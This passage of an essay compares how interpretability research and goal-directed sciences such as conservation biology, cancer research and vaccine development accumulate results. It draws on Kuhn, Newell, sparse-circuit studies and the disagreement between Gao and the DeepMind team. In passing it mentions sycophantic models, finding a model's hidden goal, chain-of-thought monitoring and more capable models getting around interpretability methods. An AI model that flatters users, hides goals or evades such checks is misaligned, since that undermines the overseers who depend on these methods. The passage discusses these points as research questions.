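4. They expect such problems to have solutions, so they notice when one resists. At first they blame the scientist who failed, but repeated failure by able people counts against the shared approach.
5. Detailed results therefore accumulate, at least until a crisis leads scientists to replace the exemplars.

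Kuhn illustrates the first step with optics before Newton. Several schools had rival theories of light, each school emphasised the phenomena its own theory explained best, and each writer began again from the foundations. Kuhn granted that they still made real discoveries, some of which Newton used, so the lack of a shared theory had slowed the accumulation of findings but not prevented it.

Shared exemplars are one way to meet the conditions, but the argument doesn't show that they are the only way. People who trusted the same instrument or test could also start where the last paper ended and compare their answers. Kuhn's argument also requires less theoretical agreement than it first seems to. He observed that scientists can agree on which solutions are exemplary while disagreeing about how to interpret them.

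Kuhn also noticed that a paradigm can isolate a community from urgent problems. A problem such as designing a lasting peace may not be a suitable puzzle, because it may have no solution. A field could therefore accumulate results steadily while drifting away from the purpose that attracted its members.

### Good experiments that did not add up

Experimental psychologists had plenty of good results in 1973, but Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI who also studied human thought, doubted that these would ever add up to a science. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) commented on papers by some of his favourite experimenters. It listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had investigated and 24 either/or questions they asked, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. Psychologists hoped to settle such questions one by one, as in the game of twenty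 questions, but the issues usually became muddier. For example, people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report them ear by ear than pair by pair. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this, and Newell was confident that the latest explanation would not settle it either.

Newell gave two reasons why psychology's findings did not accumulate. First, people can do the same task by different methods, so an average may describe nobody, and a critic can always suggest a method that the experimenter had not considered. Second, psychologists carried forward only loose summaries of earlier experiments, usually the answer to one of the either/or questions, so nobody could tell whether an old result was compatible with a new one.

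These psychologists already shared a broad theory, that the mind processes information, and Newell explicitly denied that the lack of such a theory was the problem. Sharing a theory this general is therefore not enough for findings to accumulate. Newell suggested building models complete enough to perform the experimental task, building one model that could perform many tasks, or having everyone study a single complex task, such as chess. He thought it hardly mattered which task they chose, as long as it forced them to relate their studies closely to one another.

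Muthukrishna and Henrich (2019), in *A problem in theory*, consider general theory more important. By some estimates, half of psychology's published findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies, and many reformers blamed poor statistics. Muthukrishna and Henrich agreed that the statistics needed improving, but thought this would only make individual findings more reliable, without a theory to connect them. When physicists seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light, they suspected an error because special relativity had explained so much else. But no general theory predicts whether students will walk more slowly after a reminder of old age, so if one study finds the effect and another does not, psychologists can't tell whether the finding was false or the two populations differ.

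In a published reply, Hastings and colleagues agreed that theory helps a science to accumulate, partly by helping researchers coordinate evidence and interpret new findings. But one of Muthukrishna and Henrich's own examples also supports Newell's idea of a common task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Researchers who studied mostly Western players concluded that fairness means sharing equally, but norms of fairness turned out to vary between societies. Researchers could discover this because people in different places had played the same game. Muthukrishna and Henrich would add that a good theory predicts where to look for such differences, so researchers don't have to settle for whichever societies are convenient to visit.

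The DeepMind team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were informative because they contradicted the team's hypothesis about why interpretable components should generalise. The task exposed the failure, but the team would have learned much less from the same scores if it had merely been trying out a new tool.

### Tools that people with different theories can share

Newell was more optimistic about AI, which he thought had "the ingredients of accumulation". New programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. Researchers could recognise this as progress without agreeing on what intelligence is.

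Recent work in interpretability shares some of these features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it well when they disabled the rest of the model by fixing its activations at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

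The team also tried the reverse, disabling only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and the model did much worse at the task. By this measure, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

One circuit even enabled the researchers to predict mistakes. It determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, when the list is inside another, with two. A component marks each opening bracket, and the model averages these marks over all n tokens so far:

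depth signal = (number of opening brackets) / n

A later component chooses the double bracket if the signal is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list gives a signal of 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested list gives 2/10 = 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list gives only 2/20 = 0.1, so we would expect the model to wrongly choose a single bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists cause this mistake and also fool ordinary models of similar ability. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list makes the model wrongly choose the double bracket.

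Gao and colleagues released their models, circuits and code, and other researchers have built on the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines one of these models weight by weight and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role of their own, which was not true of an ordinary model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the team's main results but also presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations". *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar limitation in image models, where removing weights after training made the remaining weights more modular but did not make the computation more modular.

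Researchers have also begun to score circuits in ways that others can reuse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives two scores for each of 16 circuits that predict the next word of a children's story. If the full model gives the expected word a probability P, the scores for faithfulness, F, and completeness, C, are in essence

F = P(word, with only the circuit active) / P
C = P(word, with the circuit disabled) / P

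A good circuit has an F near 1 and a C near 0. For circuits of 20 neurons, F averaged 1.01 and the median C was 0.12, so disabling a typical circuit made the expected word about eight times less likely. In some cases a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but disabling it left much of the expected word's probability intact. The model apparently had other routes to the same word, and a team that reported only F would have missed them.

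Comparisons like these can also bear on disputes about theory. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder components. Researchers who disagree about superposition can all use this result.

But every measure depends on assumptions. Researchers who count a circuit's connections assume that smaller circuits are easier to understand, and those who fix activations at their averages assume that this does not disturb the model in some other way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is entirely safe. Common tools let researchers with different theories build on one another's results as long as they accept such assumptions. The replication reproduced the circuits but called these assumptions into question, and the disagreement shifted to whether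 passing the test means that a circuit is faithful.

### Should the field agree on assumptions or on problems?

Alignment researchers have made their own proposals for working together without a common theory. Adam Shimi suggested sorting research by how it contributes to the aim of making AIs well-behaved. Some researchers try to clarify what "AIs" will be like, others try to clarify what "well-behaved" means, and others assume answers to both questions and look for solutions. Readers of alignment research often had to know the author to see how the work fitted in, whereas readers in complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, can recognise the type of result without knowing who wrote the paper.

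Shimi opposed choosing a single paradigm for the whole field, because a full theory of an abstraction such as agency might take decades, and researchers who settled on a definition of the problem now would probably choose the wrong one. Shimi's scheme lets several sets of assumptions coexist, provided that authors make them explicit. One critic replied that the scheme was itself an attempt to give the field a paradigm, though a flexible one, and Shimi largely agreed.

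Thomas Kwa doubts that paradigms form by researchers explaining their assumptions. On Kwa's reading of Kuhn, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that people with rival approaches already consider acute. On this view, researchers should ask other camps which problems matter to them, then solve those problems using their own methods. The camps don't need to agree about concepts, but they do need to find the same results impressive.

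### Two standards of progress

The disagreement between Leo Gao and Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind is a good test of both proposals, because everyone involved wants advanced AI to go well. In December 2025, the same month the DeepMind team explained its change of course, Gao defended full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding a network's mechanisms would help researchers choose between hypotheses they cannot tell apart from its behaviour alone, much as a debugger shows a programmer what a program is doing. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks that people who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working.

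Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. Researchers make progress when they find simpler circuits that pass stricter tests of faithfulness. A well-known circuit from 2022 had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the other main part of each layer. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. The comparison is imperfect because the team trained new models to be interpretable, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so the field will not run out of targets soon.

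Google DeepMind instead wants to judge ambitious work by how much it helps on tasks. It also sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough to help with the most capable systems. Gao and colleagues largely agree about efficiency. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the best ones. They value sparse models because researchers who fully understood a small model might learn what to look for in a larger one.

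Rohin Shah, replying to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, questioned the goal itself. He argued that no person could hold all the detail of a capable model in mind. Answering only one question at a time would not help much, because people would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer. They could settle for answers that are more reliable than other methods provide, but he saw no reason to call that goal ambitious instead of pragmatic. Even that had come to look difficult to him, because networks compensate for damage and some components counteract others. He still supported most of the research Gao listed and suspected that they might not disagree much about what to do.

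Shah's objection makes full understanding look unattainable, but it is less of a problem for Gao's measures, because researchers can use them to tell whether one explanation is better than another even if no explanation is ever complete.

Researchers who share a goal and accept the same results can still disagree about how much progress those results represent. For Gao, the bracket circuit is progress because it is small, passes the test and predicts mistakes correctly. By the DeepMind team's standards, it is only a partial success. The team considers handmade adversarial examples a good test of understanding, and the long lists are such examples. But it thinks findings about tiny models may be quirks that do not generalise, so it expects projects that use them to have an especially convincing North Star and proxy task.

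Shimi's scheme identifies one source of the disagreement, which is that the two sides make different assumptions about "AIs". Gao expects AGI to be very different from today's models, while the DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to them. They have no obvious dispute about good behaviour. However, the scheme has no place for a dispute about what counts as evidence that someone understands a network. Stating both sides' assumptions more fully would help readers follow the disagreement, but would not resolve it.

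Kwa's advice is more useful here because it suggests work for each side. Gao's team could solve a problem that DeepMind considers important, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and do it better than simpler methods. The team could build on a preliminary experiment in which it trained a sparse model to match an ordinary model's computations, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. The researchers changed the component of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and made the ordinary model much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single mark. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as refusing requests. The DeepMind team could show that its simple methods still work on a very different kind of model, which Gao has reason to doubt.

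A commenter on the DeepMind essay argued that solving problems like the team's proxy tasks is what proves a field has a paradigm. But this standard favours approaches that produce results early. If an approach needs ten years to solve its first recognised problem, outsiders can't easily distinguish it before then from one that will never work.

The two sides also want different things to accumulate. Gao hopes for findings about mechanisms, so that patterns found in one model help researchers interpret the next. Google DeepMind's researchers think most insights about current models are not directly useful for safety and are mainly valuable as evidence of which methods work. When they found components that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person, they valued the result more as evidence that autoencoders can lead to discoveries than for what it revealed about invented answers.

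### Ngo and Shah on science and engineering

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's essay, Richard Ngo renewed his objection to working backwards from impact. He argued that it steers people away from major discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, would have struggled if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years.

Ngo also complained that much of AI safety no longer tries to make models more aligned, and aims mainly to persuade politicians and company leaders. Among the approaches that do try to align models, Ngo distinguished engineering from science. A scientific approach could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, researchers would know in advance that it had worked. Ngo classed ambitious interpretability as science and pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering. Pragmatic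 interpretability might in practice drift towards producing evidence to persuade people, though Ngo did not consider it a central example of this problem.

Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. He also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people would call science.

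Over several replies, Shah and Ngo worked out that they disagreed about whether engineering can be expected to help at all. Shah thought that any part of the field had at least a 10 percent chance of making things worse, but that engineering substantially reduced risk on average. Ngo was unsure whether much of the engineering was good or bad, and thought that relying on it meant "getting lucky". Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of the field that seemed robustly good to him.

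Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's view that a catastrophe is less than 50 percent likely. He pictures the chance of success as a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x stands for everything that makes success more or less likely. If x = 0, the chance is 50 percent, and work that adds 0.4 to x raises it to about 60 percent. If x = −4, the same work raises the chance only from 1.8 to 2.7 percent. If our prospects are near the middle of the curve, Shah argued, there should be many ways to improve them, and engineering should be among them.

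But mistakes also do the most damage in the middle of the curve, where subtracting 0.4 from x lowers the chance from 50 to about 40 percent. Shah's argument therefore supports engineering only if people can usually tell improvements from mistakes. He considered the possibility that they can't, but thought it an unlikely view for anyone to hold. Ngo's doubts about the effects of so much safety work are fairly close to that view.

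Another participant objected that open-ended curiosity had been a main driver of AI development, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers put this aside in favour of measures that were easier to read. If Ngo is right, AI is a poor example of common tasks leading to understanding. The ingredients of accumulation that Newell saw produced ever more capable programs, but interpretability researchers are now trying to find out how these programs work.

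### When success on a proxy should carry over

Pragmatic researchers need their results on today's models to be informative about later ones. Joshi and colleagues argue that task performance alone is not enough for this. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out the possibility that the method succeeds on the proxy but fails at the real goal.

Suppose a team finds a direction that makes a model less sycophantic. The direction may represent a wish to please the user or only the habit of paying compliments, and the team considers these equally likely. It thinks the method has an 80 percent chance of working on a future system in the first case but only a 10 percent chance in the second, which makes 45 percent overall. The method should do equally well in either case on a proxy task that counts compliments, so even a high score leaves the estimate at 45 percent.

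Now suppose that the team tests whether the model stops endorsing users' false claims when no compliments are involved. It expects this to work with a probability of 0.9 if the direction represents a wish to please and 0.1 if it represents compliments. If the test succeeds, the probability that the direction represents a wish to please rises to 90 percent, and the chance of success on the future system becomes

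0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

or 73 percent. The team could design this more informative test only because it had two hypotheses about what the direction represents.

Even with the right explanation, a method may do worse in a new setting because the mix of cases is different. The theory of causal transportability, which Joshi and colleagues recommend to the field, studies when researchers can correct for this. In a simple case, let z be a condition that affects how well an intervention works. If P describes the setting that researchers have tested and P* the new one, then

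P*(success) = Σ P(success | z) × P*(z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose steering against sycophancy works in 90 percent of short conversations and 40 percent of long ones. If 80 percent of conversations are short, it works in 80 percent of cases overall. In a system that people use mainly for long tasks, so that only 10 percent of conversations are short, it should work in 45 percent.

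The calculation is valid only if length is the condition that matters and steering works as well as it did before in each kind of conversation. The formula doesn't specify which conditions to include, so researchers need a hypothesis about why the intervention works, which a shared goal can't supply. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether transportability's criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. A more capable model might also get around methods that worked on earlier models.

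Researchers also disagree about which proxies are most likely to carry over to future systems. One reader of the DeepMind essay preferred models constructed to have the properties expected of those systems, arguing that the real problems in today's models are too different from future ones. The DeepMind side replied that constructed models are useful for testing one phenomenon, but that a good proxy in a real model is preferable because it is more realistic. Findings may fail to carry over either because a constructed model reproduces the expected problem inaccurately or because later systems do not share the real model's problem.

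Researchers can also draw different lessons from the same failure. The DeepMind team put less effort into sparse autoencoders after their probes generalised poorly. Joshi and colleagues interpret similar results as a sign that the training data did not sufficiently determine which components should generalise, so they see a reason to improve autoencoders rather than discard them. The DeepMind team's decision makes sense for people with limited time and other options, but the results do not rule out autoencoders for someone who accepts Joshi and colleagues' explanation and can act on it.

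One critic thinks the pragmatic approach is a trap for interpretability researchers. They do the extra work of studying a model's internals, yet have to compete on a chosen metric with simpler methods that don't require that work. Projects then survive only if they improve the metric, whatever they teach people about the model. The critic therefore wants researchers to commit either to understanding or to the metric. If the critic is right, pragmatic researchers will gradually lose the explanations they need to judge when their results will carry over.

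The DeepMind team's own advice partly avoids this problem. The team considers comparison with simpler methods crucial when a project contributes a method. When it contributes an explanation, researchers mainly have to derive a nontrivial prediction and check it, though the explanation must still matter for safety. Whether people keep these standards separate will depend on what teams and their funders reward. The team's 2026 study of DiffusionGemma is at least one counterexample to the critic's prediction, since it investigated how much of a new kind of model people can read and did not have to beat a rival method.

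## How have other goal-directed sciences made progress?

Researchers in several other fields had an urgent practical aim before they had a satisfactory theory. Conservation biologists want to prevent extinctions, cancer researchers want to reduce cancer deaths, and vaccine developers want to prevent infectious diseases. These fields are old enough for us to compare what a shared purpose gave them with what they had to get elsewhere.

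### Conservation biology and its borrowed theory

Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, called the new field a "crisis discipline", whose members have to act before they know all the facts. He wrote that it relates to ecology as surgery does to physiology. In western New Guinea, for example, logging and settlement were advancing so fast that the Indonesian government fixed the boundaries of a system of national parks in 1981. When experts recommended the sites, no biologist had ever visited two of the largest. Later expeditions confirmed that these areas had distinctive plants and animals, but development soon left room for only minor changes to the boundaries.

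Conservation biology's purpose brought together people who were already doing the work. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, one scientist remembers Soulé phoning with an invitation to a meeting about conservation. When the scientist asked what that was, Soulé replied, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!"

Soulé divided the field's assumptions into normative and functional ones. The normative assumptions include "Diversity of organisms is good", which he admitted nobody could test or prove. The functional assumptions describe how natural systems work, and he took them from ecology, population genetics and biogeography (the study of where species live). He thus separated values from hypotheses, whereas a theory of impact combines them.

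Zoos show how the borrowing worked. A small captive population loses genetic variation because each generation inherits only a sample of the previous generation's genes. Population geneticists already had a formula for the share that remains after t generations:

Hₜ / H₀ = (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

Here N is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than the number of animals because some leave few or no offspring. Soulé presented calculations for zoos that want to keep 90 percent of the original variation for 200 years. If a species has a new generation every 10 years, 200 years is 20 generations, and a population of constant size needs an N of about 95. If it has a new generation every 5 years, it needs about 190. The 90 percent and the 200 years came from conservationists' goals, and the rest of the calculation came from genetics.

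Conservation biologists also developed some theory of their own, mostly by combining borrowed parts. Population viability analysis estimates how many individuals a species needs to survive in the long term. It accounts for inbreeding, changes in the environment, and chance variation in births, deaths and sex ratio. Researchers in separate fields had studied these factors, but choosing the size of a reserve requires knowing their joint effect. Soulé expected the work to contribute to theoretical population biology, and the US Forest Service was already starting to use it. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* observes that some of the field's core tools are not theories or models in the ordinary sense.

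Conservationists share a mission but disagree about what they are trying to save. Before the 1980s, some focused on species and others on local populations, ecosystems or genetic variation. They then agreed to make biodiversity the field's focus, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports continuing debate about what biodiversity is and whether it should be the focus. *What is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2012) revised Soulé's principles to give people a larger role, since humans now dominate so much of the world.

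*Revisiting Soule 1985* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2021) notes that conservation biology has its own society, many journals and thousands of professionals. By that measure the field has been a great success, but its growth doesn't show whether it has achieved its purpose. Soulé hoped only that biologists could slow the destruction of biodiversity, and measuring that would require knowing how many species would have disappeared without their work.

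### The war on cancer

American cancer researchers had a goal that seemed much easier to measure. In December 1971 President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which greatly expanded their work and became known as the "war on cancer". The researchers agreed on little theory, and Pierotti (2017), in *The molecular understanding of cancer*, recalls that they still disagreed about whether cancer came from viruses or from exposure to external agents. Pierotti thinks the hope of defeating cancer within a few years failed because people knew too little about the disease.

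In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), Bailar and Smith concluded that the United States was losing the war on cancer. They thought the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers combined, which removes the effect of an ageing population. The study found that cancer deaths rose from 170.2 per 100,000 people in 1962 to 185.1 in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*. Bailar and Smith acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers, but recommended shifting research emphasis from treatment to prevention.

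Critics attacked the measure. One of their objections was that an age-adjusted rate can mislead when the trend differs between age groups. Suppose 88 percent of the standard population is under 65, and that cancer deaths per 100,000 fall from 60 to 50 in this group but rise from 1,000 to 1,100 among older people. The age-adjusted rate goes from

0.88 × 60 + 0.12 × 1,000 ≈ 173

to

0.88 × 50 + 0.12 × 1,100 = 176

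so it rises even though the rate for most of the population has fallen by a sixth. Critics also argued that doctors had not yet put completed research into practice. As Bailar (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, recounts, the Senate asked the National Cancer Institute to convene a committee on how to measure progress, which published its report in 1990. Even a goal as clear as fewer cancer deaths did not give researchers an agreed measure of success.

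The verdict also depended on when people asked. In 1997 Bailar and a co-author, Heather Gornik, calculated that the death rate had fallen by 1 percent between 1991 and 1994. The National Cancer Institute (1997) pointed out that its own earlier calculation had shown a fall of 2.6 percent. UChicago Medicine's *News from the cancer front* (1997) reports that Bailar and Gornik saw little reason to change the 1986 verdict of "qualified failure". But the decline continued, as Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found:

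| Cancer deaths per 100,000, age-standardised | 1970 | Peak | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 249.3 | 279.8 (1990) | 221.1 |
| Women | 163.0 | 175.3 (1991) | 153.7 |

*The role of aging in cancer* reports that the rate for all cancers was 27 percent lower in 2019 than in 1971. It does not call the campaign an unqualified success, because progress varied so much between cancers and between groups of people.

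Meanwhile, basic research had produced the theory that the campaign lacked at the start. In the 1980s researchers came to explain tumours by changes in a small number of genes that control cell division, called oncogenes. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* lists several ways in which a cell can activate an oncogene, including a mutation, extra copies of the gene, or the insertion of viral DNA nearby. The theory was compatible with both sides of the earlier dispute, since viruses can insert DNA and some chemicals cause mutations. The theory also led to drugs that target particular molecular faults, although tumours often become resistant to them.

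Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* describes how the oncogene theory and new techniques for manipulating DNA spread together as a "standardized" package that many laboratories could adopt. The package connected laboratories whose lines of research had been separate. These researchers had all wanted to defeat cancer before the package existed, so their shared goal cannot explain why their work converged when it did.

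The purpose did help to fund the research. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* cites an editorial in *Nature* that credits the 1971 act with great advances, largely through a better understanding of cancer biology. The editorial also credits the act with methods that later helped against COVID-19. It is harder to determine how much of the fall in deaths is due to this understanding. For instance, deaths from lung cancer fall when people stop smoking, even if no one understands oncogenes.

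### Does a science have to mature first?

In the 1970s, three German scholars of science, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, proposed a general account that would explain the campaign's slow start. They called it finalization, from the Latin *finis* ("end" or "purpose"). *Linking Theory and Practice* (Mayntz and Schimank, 1998) summarises it in three phases. At first, a field has no theory strong enough to organise its research. It then acquires a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, and researchers work out the basic theory. In both phases, a preoccupation with applications tends to harm the field. In the third phase, the basic theory is mature, and researchers have many equally interesting problems with no scientific reason to prefer one to another. They can then use outside goals to choose between these problems and guide further theory.

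For example, once physicists had the basic equations of fluid flow, they had no theoretical reason to study wings before pipes. Aircraft designers could give them a practical reason without interfering with the theory. *Finalization in Science* (2011), a reissued collection of essays on the thesis, describes mature sciences of this kind as "closed theories", which scientists can no longer improve by small changes.

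The thesis fits some of the history well. Zoos could use population genetics because its basic theory already existed, whereas Congress set a goal for cancer research while researchers still disagreed about what caused the disease.

Many German scientists saw the thesis as a threat to their independence, and the public debate was often bitter. Mayntz and Schimank think the debate almost prevented calm discussion of the thesis itself. Philosophers questioned whether any theory is ever closed in the required sense. Newtonian mechanics would once have seemed as closed as a theory could be. If people can recognise a closed theory only in retrospect, the thesis is of little use to anyone deciding what to fund now.

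Later research on fields such as energy, the environment and cancer supported the basic idea that outside goals can guide a science without harming it, but added so many qualifications that the three phases lost their sharp boundaries. Sociologists who observed laboratories found outside influences at every stage. In one case that Mayntz and Schimank describe, a biology group's budget helped determine whether it could use mice or rats, and the choice of animal significantly changed both its results and the theoretical arguments it based on them.

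The war on cancer also fits the thesis less well than it first seems to. Public money for a practical goal helped an immature science develop its theory, although the theory came too late to fulfil the original promises. This is partly compatible with the thesis, because its proponents accepted that practical problems bring money and institutions to young fields. On this reading, a field is harmed when people demand applications before it has much to apply.

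### Vaccines and the stepping stones of research

Vaccine developers are a harder case for the thesis because they have often succeeded without a mature theory. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, points out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics. Similarly, a vaccine developer needs to know how to produce immunity but doesn't have to understand everything the immune system does in response.

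Jonas Salk, who developed the first widely used polio vaccine, started from a method that had already worked against influenza. *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists, recounts that Salk had helped create an influenza vaccine from killed virus. The US Army gave it to eight million soldiers and reduced their infections by 92 percent in that year's epidemic. Salk then applied the same techniques to polio, building on the work of John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins, who had found a way to grow the virus in cultures of ordinary tissue.

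*Vaccine innovation, translational research and the management of knowledge accumulation* (Yaqub and Nightingale, 2012) uses polio to show how fragmented findings can accumulate. Laboratory results may hold only under simplified conditions, so researchers need to work towards the complexity of real use in steps. For polio, many of these steps were experiments on monkeys. Monkeys do not normally catch polio, but the virus paralyses them if researchers inject it into their brains. This is very different from an ordinary human infection, but it gave researchers a clear result they could all recognise. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral vaccine, estimated in 1956 that the work had so far taken about 9,000 monkeys, 150 chimpanzees and 133 human volunteers (quoted in Understanding Animal Research, *A disease on the brink of eradication*).

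The last step was a trial in the population that the vaccine was meant to protect. According to Distillations, 1.6 million children in 44 states took part in the 1954 trial of Salk's vaccine. The trial had to be enormous because most children never developed serious polio. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children become paralysed in a season. With 1,000 children in each group, researchers would expect half a case among the unvaccinated and could learn almost nothing. With 200,000 in each group, they would expect 100 cases among the unvaccinated and only 30 among the vaccinated if the vaccine prevents 70 percent of cases. If it prevents only 10 percent, they would expect 90 cases among the vaccinated, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10, so a weaker vaccine needs a larger trial.

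Yaqub distinguishes between using tests to validate a finished product and using them as experiments, where researchers vary the conditions to find out where and why a product fails. When a test is used only for validation, a failure gives little indication of what to change. An unrealistic animal model can be useful for experiments if researchers know what it represents. Chimpanzees can catch HIV but rarely develop AIDS, so researchers can use them to test whether a vaccine prevents infection, but not whether it slows the disease.

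HIV researchers had much the same purpose as polio researchers, and almost $1 billion a year to spend on it. But people's immune systems do not clear HIV, so developers had no successful immune response to copy. Because a vaccine that accidentally infected someone would do permanent harm, developers also ruled out the usual methods of using killed or weakened virus, and mostly tried single proteins from the virus instead.

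Animal models helped less than they had with polio. Researchers used related viruses in macaques, but different groups chose different strains and species, so they often could not compare their results directly. Trials in people were discouraging too. Researchers stopped one in 2007 after more people became infected in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. In 2009, another trial, which had about 16,000 participants and cost $119 million, found only a limited and temporary benefit.

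Drug treatment for HIV advanced faster, even though it also lacked a good animal model. Desperately ill patients were willing to try toxic drugs, and doctors could learn from the results. Healthy people would not have accepted the same risks from a vaccine. *Knowledge accumulation and vaccine innovation*, a thesis that compares polio with AIDS, concludes that a shared vision does much to start vaccine development, but that features of the virus can make learning inherently difficult.

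To find out whether this applies more widely, Yaqub classified HIV and 33 other diseases by how researchers could learn about them:

| | Good animal models | No good animal models |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe enough to learn from trials in people** | 5 diseases, including influenza and tetanus | 6 diseases, including measles and mumps |
| **Too dangerous to learn mainly in people** | 13 diseases, including polio and rabies | 10 diseases, including AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis |

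When Yaqub wrote, the ten diseases that were dangerous and lacked good models had either no vaccine or a poor one. Most of the other diseases had effective vaccines, and Yaqub attributes some of the exceptions, such as syphilis, to antibiotics that reduced the need for a vaccine. Health agencies have since recommended vaccines against malaria and dengue, both among the ten, so being in this group is better evidence that a vaccine will be slow and difficult to develop than that it is impossible.

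The table by itself is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who succeed with a vaccine will usually have improved their animal models along the way. The quality of the models may therefore be partly a result of success. The history of particular diseases is more persuasive. Diphtheria, polio and yellow fever all started among the difficult cases, and each got a vaccine after researchers developed better models. Animal models can also fail badly. Roelcke's *The animal model of human disease as a core concept* examines failures from around 1890, around 1960 and 2006, and uses them to question the common assumption that such models reliably predict human reactions.

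### Nelson's practical core

The economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the moon could not solve the problems of its ghettos. Politics was part of the answer, but Nelson also emphasised that practical know-how grows faster in some fields than in others. Engineers can test a wing in a wind tunnel, but educational reformers have no comparable way to test a school.

Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned this into three rules in 2008. First, a technology should itself contain most of the cause-and-effect connection between a problem and its solution. Second, people should be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Third, research is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already works. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presents the rules as guidance on where to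 invest and what to expect.

In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill explains that Sarewitz and Nelson compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both extensively, but their work has improved vaccination far more. A vaccine works in much the same way wherever it is given, and researchers can measure its effect by counting cases of disease. How well a reading method works depends heavily on the teacher, the pupils and the school, so a method that works in one classroom may work less well in another.

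This account explains Salk's success better than finalization does, because it requires a reliable practice but not a mature theory. But it leaves much to judgement. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz observe that the rules rest on an implicit theory and work as a broad rule of thumb. They propose formalizing the rules as a way to screen technologies within a wider process of choice and policy-making.

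Cancer and HIV show two further weaknesses in the rules. In 1971 the rules would have favoured prevention and improvements to existing treatments over the search for cancer genes. That might have saved more lives in the short term, but a new practical core can emerge only if somebody does research without one. The rules allow such research but advise against promising that it will solve a problem soon. HIV vaccine developers had a practical core that had worked against many other diseases, but they could not safely use it, so a core that worked on earlier problems may not suit the next one.

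### When was a shared purpose enough?

None of these fields advanced through purpose alone, but they needed different amounts of theory. Three conditions seem to account for much of the difference:

| | Feedback on the real outcome | A mature science to borrow from | Standardised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccines | Clear, after a very large trial | Virus culture and earlier vaccines, though no full theory of immunity | Monkey models with visible results |
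| HIV vaccines | Slow, costly and risky | Established vaccine methods, mostly too dangerous to use | Several animal models, often hard to compare |
| Cancer after 1971 | Available, but decades late and hard to interpret | Little at first, molecular biology later | A common package of DNA techniques from the 1980s |
| Conservation biology | Slow and often irreversible, but available from many populations | Population genetics, and parts of ecology | Few outside captive breeding |

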